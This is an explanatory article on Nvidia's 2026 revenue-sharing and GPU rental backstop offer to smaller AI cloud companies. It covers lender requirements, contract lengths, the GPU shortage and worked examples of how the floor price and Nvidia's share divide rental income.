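# Nvidia's 2026 revenue-sharing offer: what it means for smaller AI clouds and access to GPUs

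## What did Nvidia offer in July 2026?

On 1 July 2026 Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips that run AI models, announced a financing arrangement for smaller cloud companies, which it calls a "revenue-sharing and credit-support model". A cloud company that joins buys Nvidia chips and rents them out. Nvidia guarantees the company a minimum income from those chips, which makes it easier for the company to borrow the money to buy them. Nvidia also takes a share of what the company earns above the minimum.

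### Who buys GPUs and who rents them

The chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first built them to draw images for video games, which takes many simple calculations at once. Training an AI model and running the finished model to answer requests (inference) take the same kind of work. A large model can need thousands of GPUs in a building with its own large supply of power and cooling, so most companies that use GPUs rent them.

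GPUs are rented by the GPU-hour, which is one chip for one hour. In *NVIDIA AI Factory Compute Is Becoming an Investable Asset Class* (2026), Nvidia put the March 2026 price of an H100, an older model, at about $2.35 per GPU-hour for a customer renting by the year. Reported rates for the newer B200 ran from about $5.30 to $7.05. A startup renting 1,000 H100s for a year at the March price would owe about $20.6 million.

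The biggest buyers of GPUs are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. They have paid for most of the AI buildout so far out of their own cash flow, according to *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, a study from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026). Several have recently begun to borrow as well.

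Neoclouds are younger companies, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, whose main business is renting out GPUs. Patrizio (2026), in *Nvidia's Next Move?*, writes that Amazon's and Microsoft's older cloud businesses rely on general-purpose processors, while neoclouds specialise in GPUs. This fairly describes where each kind of company came from, but hyperscalers like Amazon and Microsoft also own enormous numbers of GPUs. The difference that matters for the July offer is credit, because hyperscalers can borrow cheaply on their own credit while neoclouds often have a weak credit rating or none.

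The companies that rent GPUs include AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the largest models, and a much larger number of AI-native startups, young companies whose products are built on AI. Startups such as Baseten, Fireworks AI and Together AI rent GPUs and run AI models on them for other companies. Nvidia may therefore make a chip that a neocloud owns and a startup rents to serve a software firm. Nvidia noted in a survey of its cloud partners that banks, telecoms operators, manufacturers and national AI projects also rent GPUs.

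Hyperscalers also rent from neoclouds, so a hyperscaler can be a neocloud's best customer and its rival in the same year. This makes it harder to say that one side is beating the other. Nishball and colleagues describe the standard neocloud deal up to mid-2026 as a five-year contract backed by a hyperscaler, and give the example of an $8.5 billion loan to CoreWeave that relied on Meta's commitment. AI labs rent from both kinds of cloud. In October 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Backstop a Cloud Provider’s $45 Billion Anthropic Project* described a planned 460-megawatt data centre that Nscale, a young AI cloud, would develop and Anthropic would use.

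### The announcement

Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, and Raj Mirpuri, the vice president in charge of its dealings with AI clouds, introduced the offer in a post, according to *What's Up with NVIDIA's Latest Financial Model?* (Jander, 2026). Kress has also been interim chief executive since Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November 2026.

In the post *NVIDIA Unlocks AI Compute at Scale, Inviting Partners to Power the AI Infrastructure Buildout*, Nvidia wrote that young AI companies have had little access to expensive infrastructure, and that even their long-term commitments have not been enough to unlock financing for it. The new model is meant to open up computing to startups, model builders, enterprises, research organisations and regional AI companies. The cloud companies that serve these customers are the ones that sign with Nvidia, which named two neoclouds, Sharon AI and Firmus,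 as among the first to do so. The post mentions Baseten, Fireworks AI and Together AI only as examples of the kind of customer whose demand the clouds would meet.

The offer has two parts, a revenue share and credit support. According to the post, Nvidia earns "standard product revenue and a share of the cloud revenue" on the GPUs that the deal covers, but the post doesn't give a percentage. It barely explains the credit support.

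Nvidia also promises to rent GPUs back from the cloud at a guaranteed rate if the cloud cannot find AI developers to take them, Phoebe Liu reported in The Information, a technology news outlet. She discussed her report on the outlet's daily programme the next day (The Information, *Nvidia Juggles Mixed Messages on Chip Longevity*), and *AI: Nvidia expands Revenue Share Deals with Customers*, a newsletter post by Parekh, quotes the report at length. Sharon AI, Firmus and three executives at other firms that do business with Nvidia described the terms to The Information, and an Nvidia spokesperson confirmed that the programme exists. Some people inside Nvidia call it the AI Compute Partnership.

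Financiers call such a promise a backstop. Its guaranteed rate per GPU-hour acts as a floor price. The cloud keeps all of its rental income up to the floor and splits anything above it with Nvidia. According to Nishball and colleagues, neither side wants to use the backstop, because a cloud that rented everything to Nvidia at the floor price would roughly break even or lose a little. It could still pay its lenders, which is the purpose of the backstop. Lenders had been asking for an offtake contract, in which a customer with a strong credit rating commits in advance to rent the capacity for a set period. Nvidia has such a rating, so its promise can replace the customer's.

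Nvidia had made similar promises before. In September 2025 it agreed to buy any capacity CoreWeave could not sell through 2032, a commitment then worth $6.3 billion, and by spring 2026 it had guaranteed a further $3.5 billion of customers' data-centre leases in exchange for rights to buy their stock, according to the report that Parekh quotes. The State of AI's *Nvidia to Take a Cut of Some Customers' Sales* (2026) identifies the revenue share as the new element, which seems right. In July Nvidia combined the guarantee with a share of the cloud's sales and presented this as a standing business model open to more partners.

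Nvidia did not publish the terms. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia offers to take a cut of AI cloud revenue* reported that neither Nvidia nor its partners had disclosed how they would split the revenue, and Nishball and colleagues expect each cloud to negotiate its own floor and share. By late August, Nvidia had paused some of the transactions, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia has paused parts of the revenue-sharing programme it launched in July* (2026), though the company says the model is still in place.

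### Why "compute now, payment later" is wrong

Nvidia collects its standard product revenue on the chips and then a share of the rental income, so the share comes on top of the price and replaces no part of it. Much of the early coverage made the offer sound like a deferred bill. The Next Web's *Nvidia offers AI startups compute now, payment later* (2026) suggests this in its headline, and its opening paragraph says clouds get chips for a share of later revenue "rather than paying the full cost upfront". A few paragraphs later, the same article contradicts this by reporting the terms correctly.

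Suppose a neocloud wants GPUs and related equipment worth $1 billion. According to Nishball and colleagues, lenders in this market typically advance 70 to 80 per cent of the value, so the cloud borrows $700 million to $800 million and raises the rest from its shareholders. It buys the equipment from Nvidia in an ordinary sale. Over the following years, it rents the GPUs to startups, uses the rent to repay the lenders with interest, and gives Nvidia a share of any rent above the floor price. Nvidia lends none of the money, but it promises that there will be some rent to repay the lenders from.

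In *Nvidia offers revenue sharing model for aspiring AI start-ups*, a Bloomberg story of 2 July, Savov (2026) made a different error, reporting that Nvidia would grant developers "token credits" in exchange for a share of their future sales. Quartz (2026) repeated the claim about token credits. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, wrote that cash-poor AI companies would trade a slice of their earnings for tokens, though it also accurately described how the clouds buy the hardware. The Stack likewise opened by saying that startups would get access to Nvidia's servers for a share of what they make on them.

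Nvidia's post contains no such exchange. It mentions tokens, the small pieces of text used to measure a model's output, only as something AI models produce, and the word "credit" appears only in "credit-support". The mistake assigns the cost to the wrong party. Under the terms in the post, the cloud shares its revenue, while a startup that rents from Sharon AI or Firmus pays rent as it would anywhere and gives up none of its own sales. *Nvidia launches revenue-sharing AI cloud financing* (Tarre, 2026) reported this correctly on 3 July, as did StorageReview's *NVIDIA Pairs Revenue Sharing With Credit Support to Finance AI Cloud Buildouts*.

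The distinction also determines who loses money if a cloud fails. If Nvidia had supplied the chips on credit, it would be left with the unpaid bill. Under the July offer, lenders have made the loan, and Nvidia must pay for GPU time that nobody else wants, up to an agreed price.

### What the July reporting claimed for it

Besides describing the terms, the coverage included four recurring predictions. In July, the only support for any of them was reasoning about the deal itself.

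The most appealing claim is that GPUs will reach companies that could not otherwise afford them, as The Next Web put it. Nvidia is more careful in its own post, where it mentions faster access and customers' need for commercial flexibility but does not promise lower rents. According to Jander, the guarantee gets the cloud better terms from its creditors, which lets it offer shorter contracts to startups that have cash but cannot commit for years. Startups benefit only if the cloud chooses to offer them those contracts. Evidence of this would be startups signing for a year or less on capacity that the guarantee helped to build.

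Another prediction is that smaller clouds will gain ground on the hyperscalers. The State of AI said that hyperscalers now compete with neoclouds backed financially by Nvidia, which supplies both, and that this might attract antitrust attention. Nishball and colleagues at SemiAnalysis list the growth of neoclouds among the programme's aims, and hope that clouds with a track record of a few years will be able to borrow without Nvidia's help. SemiAnalysis sells pricing data and due diligence to lenders in this market, so it has a financial interest in that outcome, though its account of how the deals work is the most detailed published in July.

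Another purpose of the offer is to make Nvidia less dependent on a few buyers, according to Chen (2026) in *Nvidia reportedly expands financing push with revenue-sharing model for AI cloud providers*. This would matter because, as The Information reported, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Oracle, Meta and Google together buy a majority of Nvidia's chips, and many of them are developing their own AI chips. Quartz likewise noted that Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, already offer customers access to their own processors. Gaining more buyers would not be enough to show that Nvidia had become less dependent on these companies, because a neocloud could buy GPUs with Nvidia's help and then rent them to Microsoft or Meta.

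If demand from AI companies cools, Nvidia will sell fewer chips and its cut of the clouds' rental income will shrink, The Next Web warned. Under its guarantee, Nvidia would also have to start paying for idle GPUs, which The State of AI saw as the real danger. The Next Web did not count this loss. It also wrote that the exposure stays on the cloud partners' books instead of Nvidia's, which cannot be right, because Nvidia has promised to rent what they fail to sell. Nvidia's shares fell on the news. Jander connected the fall with doubts about demand, because Bloomberg reported the same day that Meta, one of the largest buyers of GPUs, was setting up a business to sell computing capacity to others.

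## Why could smaller clouds and startups not get enough GPUs before?

Startups with venture capital often had the cash to rent a large GPU cluster, according to Nishball and colleagues, but were unwilling to commit to renting it for five years. A neocloud usually needed a commitment of about that length before anyone would lend it the money for the chips. The Next Web wrote of startups that previously could not afford GPUs, which is inaccurate for many of them.

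### Capital, customers and a data centre

To add a cluster (a large group of GPUs wired together to work as one machine), a neocloud needs money, customers and a building. Nishball and colleagues argue that each is hard to get without the other two. Lenders want a signed offtake contract (a customer's commitment to buy the computing capacity). Before signing, customers want proof that the cloud can pay the deposits on the equipment, and that money has to come from shareholders. Shareholders want a customer and lenders in place before they invest. Data-centre owners prefer tenants that already have customers and money, so a cloud with neither may have to put up its own building, which takes even more capital.

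*Why 20% of Neoclouds Won't Survive The AI Boom* (Burch and Margulies, 2026) described much the same loop twelve days before the SemiAnalysis study came out. According to the article, many customers won't sign a binding contract until they have seen the chips in a facility. The cloud needs a loan to buy the chips or lease the space, but it can't get one until a customer signs. Few neoclouds land a good customer in their first deal. Margulies runs American Compute, and the piece appeared under the name of Contrary, an investment adviser whose clients may hold stakes in the companies discussed. It doesn't read like a sales pitch, though, because it tells investors to be cautious about neoclouds.

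Some clouds got GPUs anyway. Nishball and colleagues write that private equity firms that had already funded several neoclouds introduced borrowers to customers, and that some of the parties took a risk. Former cryptocurrency miners had a head start because they already owned buildings with power and cooling.

Hyperscalers mostly avoid the loop, since they can pay for a cluster before they have a customer for it. In *Nvidia Is Speedrunning the Creation of a Synthetic Hyperscaler*, Tang considers this their one structural advantage over neoclouds. Hyperscalers could rent out this capacity at higher short-term rates, while lenders would finance a neocloud's hardware only once a customer had contracted for it. Tang is a partner at the investment firm Altimeter and says he may hold shares in the companies he writes about, but his account matches the others on this point.

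### What lenders would accept

GPUs are poorer security for a loan than a lorry, which a bank can sell if the borrower stops paying. Lenders will finance a data centre over 15 years, according to Burch and Margulies, but they expect GPUs to lose value quickly and discount them heavily as collateral. They rely instead on the customer's contract to rent the GPUs. The neocloud typically puts the GPUs and the contract into a separate company, and if the neocloud defaults, the lenders can take control of that company and collect the rent themselves.

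The customer's finances therefore matter more than the cloud's. Lenders call this "look-through credit". Burch and Margulies write that a $100 million equipment loan passes the credit committee easily when the customer is a Fortune 500 company, but stalls when the customer is a new startup. A signed contract for $100 million is worth little if the startup has $1 million in the bank. *AI Compute Infrastructure*, a July 2026 report by the rating agency KBRA, supports this from outside the neocloud business. It gives more weight to the durability of the cash flow than to the hardware alone.

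The standard five-year contract was with a hyperscaler or another customer with an investment-grade credit rating, which indicates a low risk of default. It was take-or-pay, meaning that the customer paid whether or not it used the GPUs. Nishball and colleagues think lenders settled on this template partly because it didn't require them to understand the business. A lender relying on Meta's promise to pay doesn't need a view on AI demand or on which network design works best. Lenders also couldn't easily predict rents several years ahead, because clouds and customers negotiate prices privately and there was no active derivatives market to indicate future prices.

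A customer like Meta could help a smaller cloud borrow cheaply. In March 2026, CoreWeave closed an $8.5 billion loan that relied on Meta's commitment, and it paid about 5.9 per cent on the fixed-rate part. The Meta contracts were worth at least $19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). Meta's own five-year bonds yielded about 5 per cent. Nishball and colleagues read the difference of only 0.9 percentage points as the lenders' charge for the risk that CoreWeave would fail to deliver.

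CoreWeave paid far more to borrow without pledging a customer's contract as security. In April 2026 it sold $1 billion of unsecured notes, which give investors no claim on particular assets, at 9.75 per cent interest. By July its five-year unsecured bonds yielded about 10 per cent. Investors in this debt were relying on CoreWeave's own ability to repay, and S&P had rated the company four steps below investment grade in *CoreWeave Inc. Assigned 'B+' Issuer Credit Rating, Outlook Stable* (2025).

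Most of the money for a cluster is borrowed, so a difference of four percentage points in the interest rate cuts profit sharply. On a loan of $750 million, raising the rate from 5.62 to 10 per cent adds about $33 million to a full year's interest. When Nishball and colleagues modelled that change, the cloud's pre-tax margin fell from 14.8 to 5.4 per cent of revenue.

CoreWeave is also among the strongest borrowers in the group. Burch and Margulies put the cost of debt at about 9 per cent for established neoclouds and 11 per cent or more for newcomers. If the SemiAnalysis model is roughly linear, a cloud borrowing at 11 per cent would have a margin of about 3 per cent, and the margin would disappear at around 12.5 per cent. A newcomer can offset some of this by charging more, and Burch and Margulies say that small clouds charge their less creditworthy customers higher rates. The startups with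 the weakest credit therefore also pay part of their clouds' higher borrowing costs.

Nishball and colleagues overstate how much lending dries up when they write that the appetite to lend drops off almost entirely outside the five-year hyperscaler deal. In May 2026, before their study appeared, CoreWeave closed a $3.1 billion loan to equip clusters for two large customers without investment-grade ratings. Investor demand exceeded the amount on offer. The interest rate was SOFR, the benchmark rate for overnight dollar loans, plus 4.50 percentage points, compared with SOFR plus 2.25 for the floating-rate part of the March loan.

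In *CoreWeave Issued Yet More Debt*, Friedman compares the two loans and attributes most of the gap in their rates to the customers' credit. The borrower was the same and the equipment was broadly similar. The May lenders even had extra protection, because CoreWeave guaranteed that debt but not the March loan. Friedman concedes that some of the gap may come from the banks selling the May loan in a wider public market with different investors. He expects a second-tier cloud without customers like Meta or Microsoft to pay at least the May rate and probably more. He says he uses AI tools heavily in his research and writing, but anyone can check both loans' rates against CoreWeave's announcements.

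Lenders also loosened the rule on contract length, but only after Nvidia had announced its offer. In August 2026 CoreWeave borrowed $2.6 billion for about five years against customer contracts averaging about three. In earlier loans of this kind, the contracts had lasted as long as the debt. This time the lenders accepted the risk that customers would leave and CoreWeave would have to replace them, and they charged SOFR plus 5.50 points. If SOFR plus 2.25 points is about 5.9 per cent, as Nishball and colleagues estimate, the August loan cost roughly 9.2 per cent, not far below the rate on CoreWeave's unsecured notes. So lenders would finance shorter contracts for one of the largest neoclouds, but at a rate that removed most of the benefit of having a contract. Three years is also still much longer than most startups want.

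### Five-year loans and one-year customers

A startup has good reasons to avoid a long contract, since it may not know how much computing it will need in two years or whether it will still exist. Nishball and colleagues describe startups that want a large cluster for a short time, so they can make enough progress to raise their next funding round and then rent again. Burch and Margulies write that customers also worry about being stuck with outdated GPUs or an above-market price, and that few will sign for longer than 12 months.

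Inference providers such as Baseten and Fireworks AI were the least flexible about contract length. According to Nishball and colleagues, they would rather go without GPUs than sign for more than a year, while AI labs can commit for three years or longer. This put inference providers at a particular disadvantage because the contracts they would accept were too short to support a normal loan.

Clouds gave up a lot of income to get long contracts. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared yearly revenue per megawatt and found that contracts of five years or more paid between a quarter and just under half of what CoreWeave earned on contracts of three to six months. Some of that gap is a reasonable discount for guaranteed income, and some may be because the long contracts were signed before rents rose. Still, a cloud that could borrow just as easily against short contracts would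 have had a strong incentive to sell more of them.

Minimum rental terms got longer. CoreWeave raised its minimum contract from one year to three in spring 2026, according to press reports cited by Tunguz (2026), a venture investor. By July, Nishball and colleagues knew of only a few neoclouds that still offered one-year rentals. Startups that couldn't find one had to rent fewer GPUs than they needed, take a GPU model they didn't want, wait a long time for the rental to start, or sign a longer contract than they wanted.

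Signing long contracts has gone badly before. Roman Chernin, a co-founder of Nebius, recalled at a panel held by The Information that during an earlier shortage, in 2022, startups signed three- and four-year deals without knowing whether they would last that long. This may be happening again. *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, published by The Information in December 2026, cites brokers who say some AI startups may have committed to more servers than they need.

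The few clouds that offered one-year rentals often wanted much of the money in advance. Nishball and colleagues report prepayments of up to 100 per cent of the contract's value. At the March price for H100s, a startup renting 1,000 of them for a year with full prepayment would pay $20.6 million before using any GPU time. In effect, the startup lends the cloud money without interest, and it could lose that money if the cloud fails to deliver. According to Nishball and colleagues, some clouds could set the prepayment high enough to pay for the entire cluster, so they needed no money of their own.

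Prepayment shifts the financing problem from the cloud to the startup, which then has to raise the money from its own investors. This was still happening after the July offer. In September 2026, The Information's *Why Compute Needs a Big Down Payment* reported that the startup behind the AI assistant Instinct was in talks to raise $1 billion while facing limits on its computing capacity.

But clouds can demand a year's rent in advance only when customers have no alternative. The prepayments are therefore also evidence of a GPU shortage, which better loans for small clouds might not have fixed.

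### Was money the main shortage?

SemiAnalysis says the main obstacle to growth was a shortage of data centres in 2025 and chip production by early 2026. By the middle of 2026, it says, finance was "one of the most significant obstacles" to making computing widely available. SemiAnalysis advises lenders, so this account suits its business, and other sources agree with only some of it.

They agree most on chips, at least for small orders. Burch and Margulies call it a misconception that GPUs are still hard to get. In June 2026 a buyer could order new servers with Nvidia's B300 chips from a reseller, pay 10 to 20 per cent down and receive them in 8 to 16 weeks. In 2025 the wait had exceeded six months. Burch and Margulies credit the change to higher memory output and more capacity for chip packaging, the step that joins processor and memory. But a reseller's delivery time is little guide to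 how long an order for tens of thousands of GPUs would take, and it doesn't show that the industry could have supplied every small cloud at once if lenders had suddenly become more willing to finance them.

Sources disagree about how scarce data centres and power were. SemiAnalysis says the supply of data centres improved considerably by early 2026. Burch and Margulies found that almost every site renting out space in the United States and Canada was full, and that utilities were quoting four to seven years for a grid connection. Building a gas plant on site would also have been slow, because turbine makers were quoting three to four years. *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026), by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, says that power, not capital, is the primary constraint on data centres. The firm was writing for people who finance these projects, so it had no obvious reason to play down the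 shortage of capital.

Cleary Gottlieb also found that neoclouds had a harder time getting finance. Investors find a data centre easier to underwrite when the tenant is a hyperscaler. If the tenant is a neocloud without an investment-grade rating, they look for a guarantee from a parent company or a hyperscaler, or judge the building by what another tenant would pay. Even CoreWeave could be affected. Lenders turned down $4 billion of debt that the investment firm Blue Owl tried to place for a CoreWeave data centre in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, according to Powerloom's *The First Fissures*, which cites Business Insider. Blue Owl and CoreWeave responded that a $500 million bridge loan was in place and the project was on schedule, according to Finviz's *Neocloud Contagion*. Project Finance International's *DC deals go short* reported that some project financiers also worried that data centres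 were taking over their whole loan book.

CoreWeave is also the best evidence that money alone was not enough. By 10 August 2026 it had raised more than $30 billion in debt and equity that year. The next day its chief executive, Michael Intrator, described its capacity as sold out, with a $104 billion order backlog, according to *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity* (Gerut, 2026). Some of the money it had raised had probably not yet produced any GPUs to rent, because turning a loan into a working cluster takes time. But few neoclouds could raise anything like as much, and CoreWeave still could not meet its customers' demand.

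Older chips were scarce too. *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that half the providers SemiAnalysis asked for 64 H100s or H200s in spring 2026 were completely sold out. Clouds had bought many of those chips years earlier, and some customers were renewing their H100 contracts for four more years. Even a startup with cash and good credit would have struggled to find any.

Chip output, buildings and power limited the total number of GPUs available. Finance had more effect on which clouds got them, because lenders favoured clouds whose customers had strong credit. If this is right, a guarantee from Nvidia could help a small cloud get GPUs sooner without doing much to ease the overall shortage.

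Small sites are an important exception. Hyperscalers want sites of 100 megawatts or more and tend to ignore small amounts of spare power, such as the two megawatts that a waste-to-energy plant might have available. Burch and Margulies see these small sites as the real opportunity for newcomers. A small cloud that has such a site and can get chips within months could need little more than a loan. In that case, easier credit would add GPUs that nobody else was going to install.

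Larger projects still need a large building, and Nishball and colleagues acknowledge that one is hard to find even for a cloud with Nvidia's guarantee on its GPUs. This helps explain why Nvidia separately guarantees data-centre leases.

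## How do the guarantee and the revenue share work?

Nvidia's guarantee lets a cloud borrow before it has signed up a customer, and in return the cloud gives Nvidia a share of its rental income. The amount depends on each year's floor price and on Nvidia's percentage of anything above it. The real terms are unpublished, so the most detailed figures come from Nishball and colleagues, who modelled a deal for the GB300, a newer and more expensive Nvidia GPU than the H100.

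### One deal from start to finish

A cloud that wants to buy, for example, 1,000 GB300s and rent them to startups first negotiates the guarantee, or backstop. According to Nishball and colleagues, the guarantee typically runs for six years, and the two sides agree in advance on a floor price for each year, deal by deal.

Legally, Nvidia becomes a customer of the cloud. The cloud buys the hardware, and Nvidia commits to renting computing from it, according to Nvidia's quarterly report for the three months to 26 July (Nvidia, 2026). If other customers offer a better rate, the cloud can sell to them instead without Nvidia's consent.

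The cloud then shows the signed agreement to lenders. Kress told investors in August that independent financiers assess every deal on its own merits (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*). Nvidia's credit is still a large part of what they assess. According to Nishball and colleagues, Nvidia's AA/Aa2 rating, near the top of the scale, takes the place of a hyperscaler's, and the more careful lenders also examine how well the cloud runs its clusters and how it plans to find customers.

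Once the loan is in place, shareholders supply the rest of the money and the cloud buys the GPUs. By October 2026, Nvidia had also invested or agreed to invest more than $7 billion directly in AI clouds, according to a tally by The Information cited by Parekh. Those investments are separate from the July offer, but they help clouds pay for the part of a GPU purchase that lenders won't finance.

The backstop doesn't pay for the data centre directly, so the cloud's rental income has to cover that as well as the loan.

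When the cluster is running, the cloud rents it out and uses the rent to repay its lenders and pay Nvidia its share. Nishball and colleagues write that the cloud can choose any customer and contract length, although Nvidia reportedly limited that freedom in practice.

If a cloud can't find customers for some of the GPUs, Nvidia rents them at that year's floor price and can use them for its own research. Clouds have had little chance to test this part of the deal. Nvidia's July-quarter report, which lists future payments under these agreements to the nearest billion dollars, shows none due before February 2027.

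The same report doesn't make clear whether a cloud that offers one-year contracts is still protected after its first customer leaves. Nvidia wrote that its commitments decrease as other customers use the capacity. This could mean that Nvidia doesn't pay for any hour that somebody else has rented. It could also mean that a GPU leaves the guarantee for good once the cloud finds a customer for it, in which case a cloud whose customer left after a year would have no protection for the other five. The first reading is more likely, because Nishball and colleagues describe Nvidia as ready to buy throughout the six years, and because a guarantee that disappeared with the first customer would be of little use to a lender.

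### Splitting the rent

For one GPU-hour, let p be the rental price that customers pay, f the floor price and s Nvidia's share. The rule is:

Nvidia receives s × (p − f) if p is greater than f, and nothing otherwise.

The cloud keeps the floor price plus the rest of the excess, or f + (1 − s) × (p − f).

Nishball and colleagues assume in their illustration that the cloud rents out its GB300s for a year at a time and charges an average of $6.75 per GPU-hour in the first year. The first-year floor is $3.68 and Nvidia's share is 40 per cent. The rent exceeds the floor by $3.07, of which Nvidia gets $1.23. The cloud keeps the other $1.84 plus the floor, or $5.52. If it rented out all 1,000 GPUs for the whole year, it would collect about $59.1 million and pass $10.8 million of it to Nvidia.

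Press reports in August put Nvidia's share at 50 per cent. With the same rent and floor, Nvidia would get about $1.54 per GPU-hour and the cloud about $5.21. The ten extra percentage points would cost the cloud about $2.7 million a year on 1,000 GPUs.

The table applies the rule to lower rents, with the floor still at $3.68.

| Rent per GPU-hour | Nvidia gets (40% share) | Cloud keeps (40% share) | Nvidia gets (50% share) | Cloud keeps (50% share) |
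|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6.75 | $1.23 | $5.52 | $1.54 | $5.21 |
| $5.00 | $0.53 | $4.47 | $0.66 | $4.34 |
| $4.00 | $0.13 | $3.87 | $0.16 | $3.84 |
| $3.68 | nothing | $3.68 | nothing | $3.68 |

A 40 per cent share is therefore much less than 40 per cent of the rent. It comes to about 18 per cent of a $6.75 rent and about 3 per cent of a $4.00 rent. Nishball and colleagues calculate that Nvidia would take an average of about 18 per cent over the six years of their scenario.

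The cloud always earns more from a customer who pays above the floor than it would from Nvidia, but near the floor the difference is small. At a rent of $4.00 and a 40 per cent share, the cloud gains only 19 cents per GPU-hour by finding a customer. If winning and supporting that customer costs more than 19 cents per GPU-hour, the cloud would do better to leave the GPUs with Nvidia. At $6.75 the gain is $1.84, so these costs hardly matter in a strong market.

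The actual contracts may be more complicated than the rule. Nvidia wrote that it will take part in the revenue share "if certain criteria are met" and did not list them. The obvious one is that rents exceed the floor, but there could be others, such as a minimum total income.

The cloud's income also depends on whether the contract compares rent with the floor for each GPU or for the whole cluster. Suppose the cloud rents out 800 of its 1,000 GPUs at $6.75 an hour each and can't find customers for the other 200. If the comparison is for each GPU, Nvidia takes 40 per cent of the rent above the $3.68 floor on the 800 and pays the floor for the 200, which leaves the cloud with about $5,154 an hour. If the comparison is for the whole cluster, the cloud's $5,400 an hour from customers is above the combined floor of $3,680. Nvidia then pays nothing for the idle GPUs and takes 40 per cent of the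 excess, which leaves the cloud with $4,712 an hour.

Over a year, the difference comes to almost $3.9 million. Nvidia said its commitment shrinks as customers use capacity, and it promised to rent whatever stays unsold. Both suggest that it treats each GPU separately. If so, at these prices, Nvidia's payments for idle GPUs would equal its share of the rent if the cloud had customers for about three-quarters of the cluster.

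### How the floor sets the size of the loan

When a customer has signed for only a year, a lender can count on the floor price but not on the rent staying at $6.75. According to Nishball and colleagues, banks therefore limit the loan to what the cloud could repay if it had to rent its GPUs to Nvidia at the floor price.

Banks use the debt service coverage ratio, which is a project's cash income divided by the interest and principal due in the same period. A ratio of 1.0 means the project can only just make its payments. Banks want at least 1.3 with the backstop in use, particularly in the first few years, so income could fall by 23 per cent before the cloud missed a payment. This test typically produces the 70 to 80 per cent loans described earlier.

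Suppose a cloud has the $3.68 floor from the illustration by Nishball and colleagues, and assume that electricity, data-centre space, staff and repairs cost $0.90 per GPU-hour. If Nvidia rented every GPU, the cloud would have $2.78 left from each hour. The lender would let it owe at most that amount divided by 1.3, or about $2.14 per GPU-hour, in interest and principal. On 1,000 GPUs, those payments would come to about $18.7 million in the first year, leaving the cloud about $5.6 million as a safety margin.

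The floor then falls, because older GPUs rent for less as newer ones arrive. In the illustration by Nishball and colleagues, it averages $2.36 per GPU-hour over the six years, so the last five years must average about $2.10. If the floor fell at a constant rate, it would have to drop about 18 per cent a year, ending near $1.35. If running costs stayed at $0.90, the loan payments the floor could support would shrink from $2.14 in the first year to about $0.34 in the sixth. The cloud would have to make almost three-quarters of its loan payments in the first three years.

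At an assumed interest rate of 8 per cent, with one payment at the end of each year, that schedule would support a loan of about $49,000 per GPU. Raising the floor by 10 per cent in every year would increase the loan by about 16 per cent. The loan grows faster than the floor because the running costs don't change, so all of the extra income is available for repayments. A cloud that is short of money therefore has reason to bargain hard for a higher floor, which would also leave less rent for Nvidia to share. In the first year, the same 10 per cent increase would cut Nvidia's income from $1.23 to $1.08 per GPU-hour.

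Nishball and colleagues place their example near the bottom of the likely range and expect most clouds to negotiate higher floors. The only figure they could check it against comes from Sharon AI, which disclosed a total backstop value that averages about $2.33 per GPU-hour, slightly below their $2.36. One deal isn't enough to show what other clouds will get, but it suggests the example is realistic.

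Nishball and colleagues expected the first loans of this kind to carry a higher interest rate than the roughly 5.9 per cent on a hyperscaler-backed loan, but a lower one than the roughly 10 per cent on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds. Lenders had reason to charge more than Nvidia's credit alone would suggest, because they were new to the structure and Nvidia's promise doesn't remove every risk.

The backstop protects lenders if too few customers want the GPUs. It probably protects them much less if the cloud installs the GPUs late or can't keep them running. Verdict reported that Nvidia's 2025 agreement to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity applies only if CoreWeave meets standards for delivery and availability. The July contracts are unlikely to oblige Nvidia to pay for a cluster that doesn't work.

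The backstop also doesn't guarantee what the GPUs will be worth after six years. Nvidia covers that kind of risk in a separate scheme with Apollo, BlackRock and four other financial firms. In some of those projects, Nvidia may support the hardware's residual value (its value at the end of the financing) for up to 25 per cent of a project. A lender to a cloud in the July programme has to recover its money from the rent, which is another reason to demand early repayment.

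### Why a cloud might accept a lower return

Nishball and colleagues estimate that a cloud with the backstop would earn 25.4 per cent a year by renting out its GPUs on one-year contracts. Without the backstop, it would earn 40.7 per cent at the same rents, because it would keep all the rental income. If Nvidia were the only renter, the return would be about zero or slightly negative. These are internal rates of return, which give more weight to money that arrives earlier.

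A cloud earns a return of 25.4 per cent under the offer rather than 40.7 per cent, but the higher return is available only to a cloud that can pay for the cluster without Nvidia. Nishball and colleagues argue that without the backstop there would be no cluster. That is plausible for a newcomer whose customers have weak credit and want short contracts, but less convincing for a company like CoreWeave, which could already borrow against contracts shorter than its debt.

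If the backstop cut a stronger cloud's interest rate on the toy loan of $49,000 per GPU from 10 per cent to 5.62 per cent, the rate on the best hyperscaler-backed debt, the cloud would save about 25 cents per GPU-hour in the first year. The revenue share would cost it $1.23 per GPU-hour, about five times as much. The offer is therefore an expensive way to get a lower interest rate, and it makes much more sense for a cloud that couldn't get the loan otherwise.

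Protection against falling rents also has value. Suppose the market rent in the first year were $3.00 instead of $6.75. In the toy case, a cloud with no backstop would have $2.10 per GPU-hour after running costs but owe its lenders $2.14, so it would have to find more money or miss a payment. With the backstop, it could rent to Nvidia at $3.68 and have $2.78 after running costs. Its shareholders would still own the company, though they would make little or nothing.

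That protection lets the cloud offer short contracts, which pay more at first. Nishball and colleagues estimate that a GB300 rents for about $4.00 per GPU-hour when the customer fixes the price for six years. The one-year rate starts at $6.75, of which the cloud keeps $5.52 after paying Nvidia.

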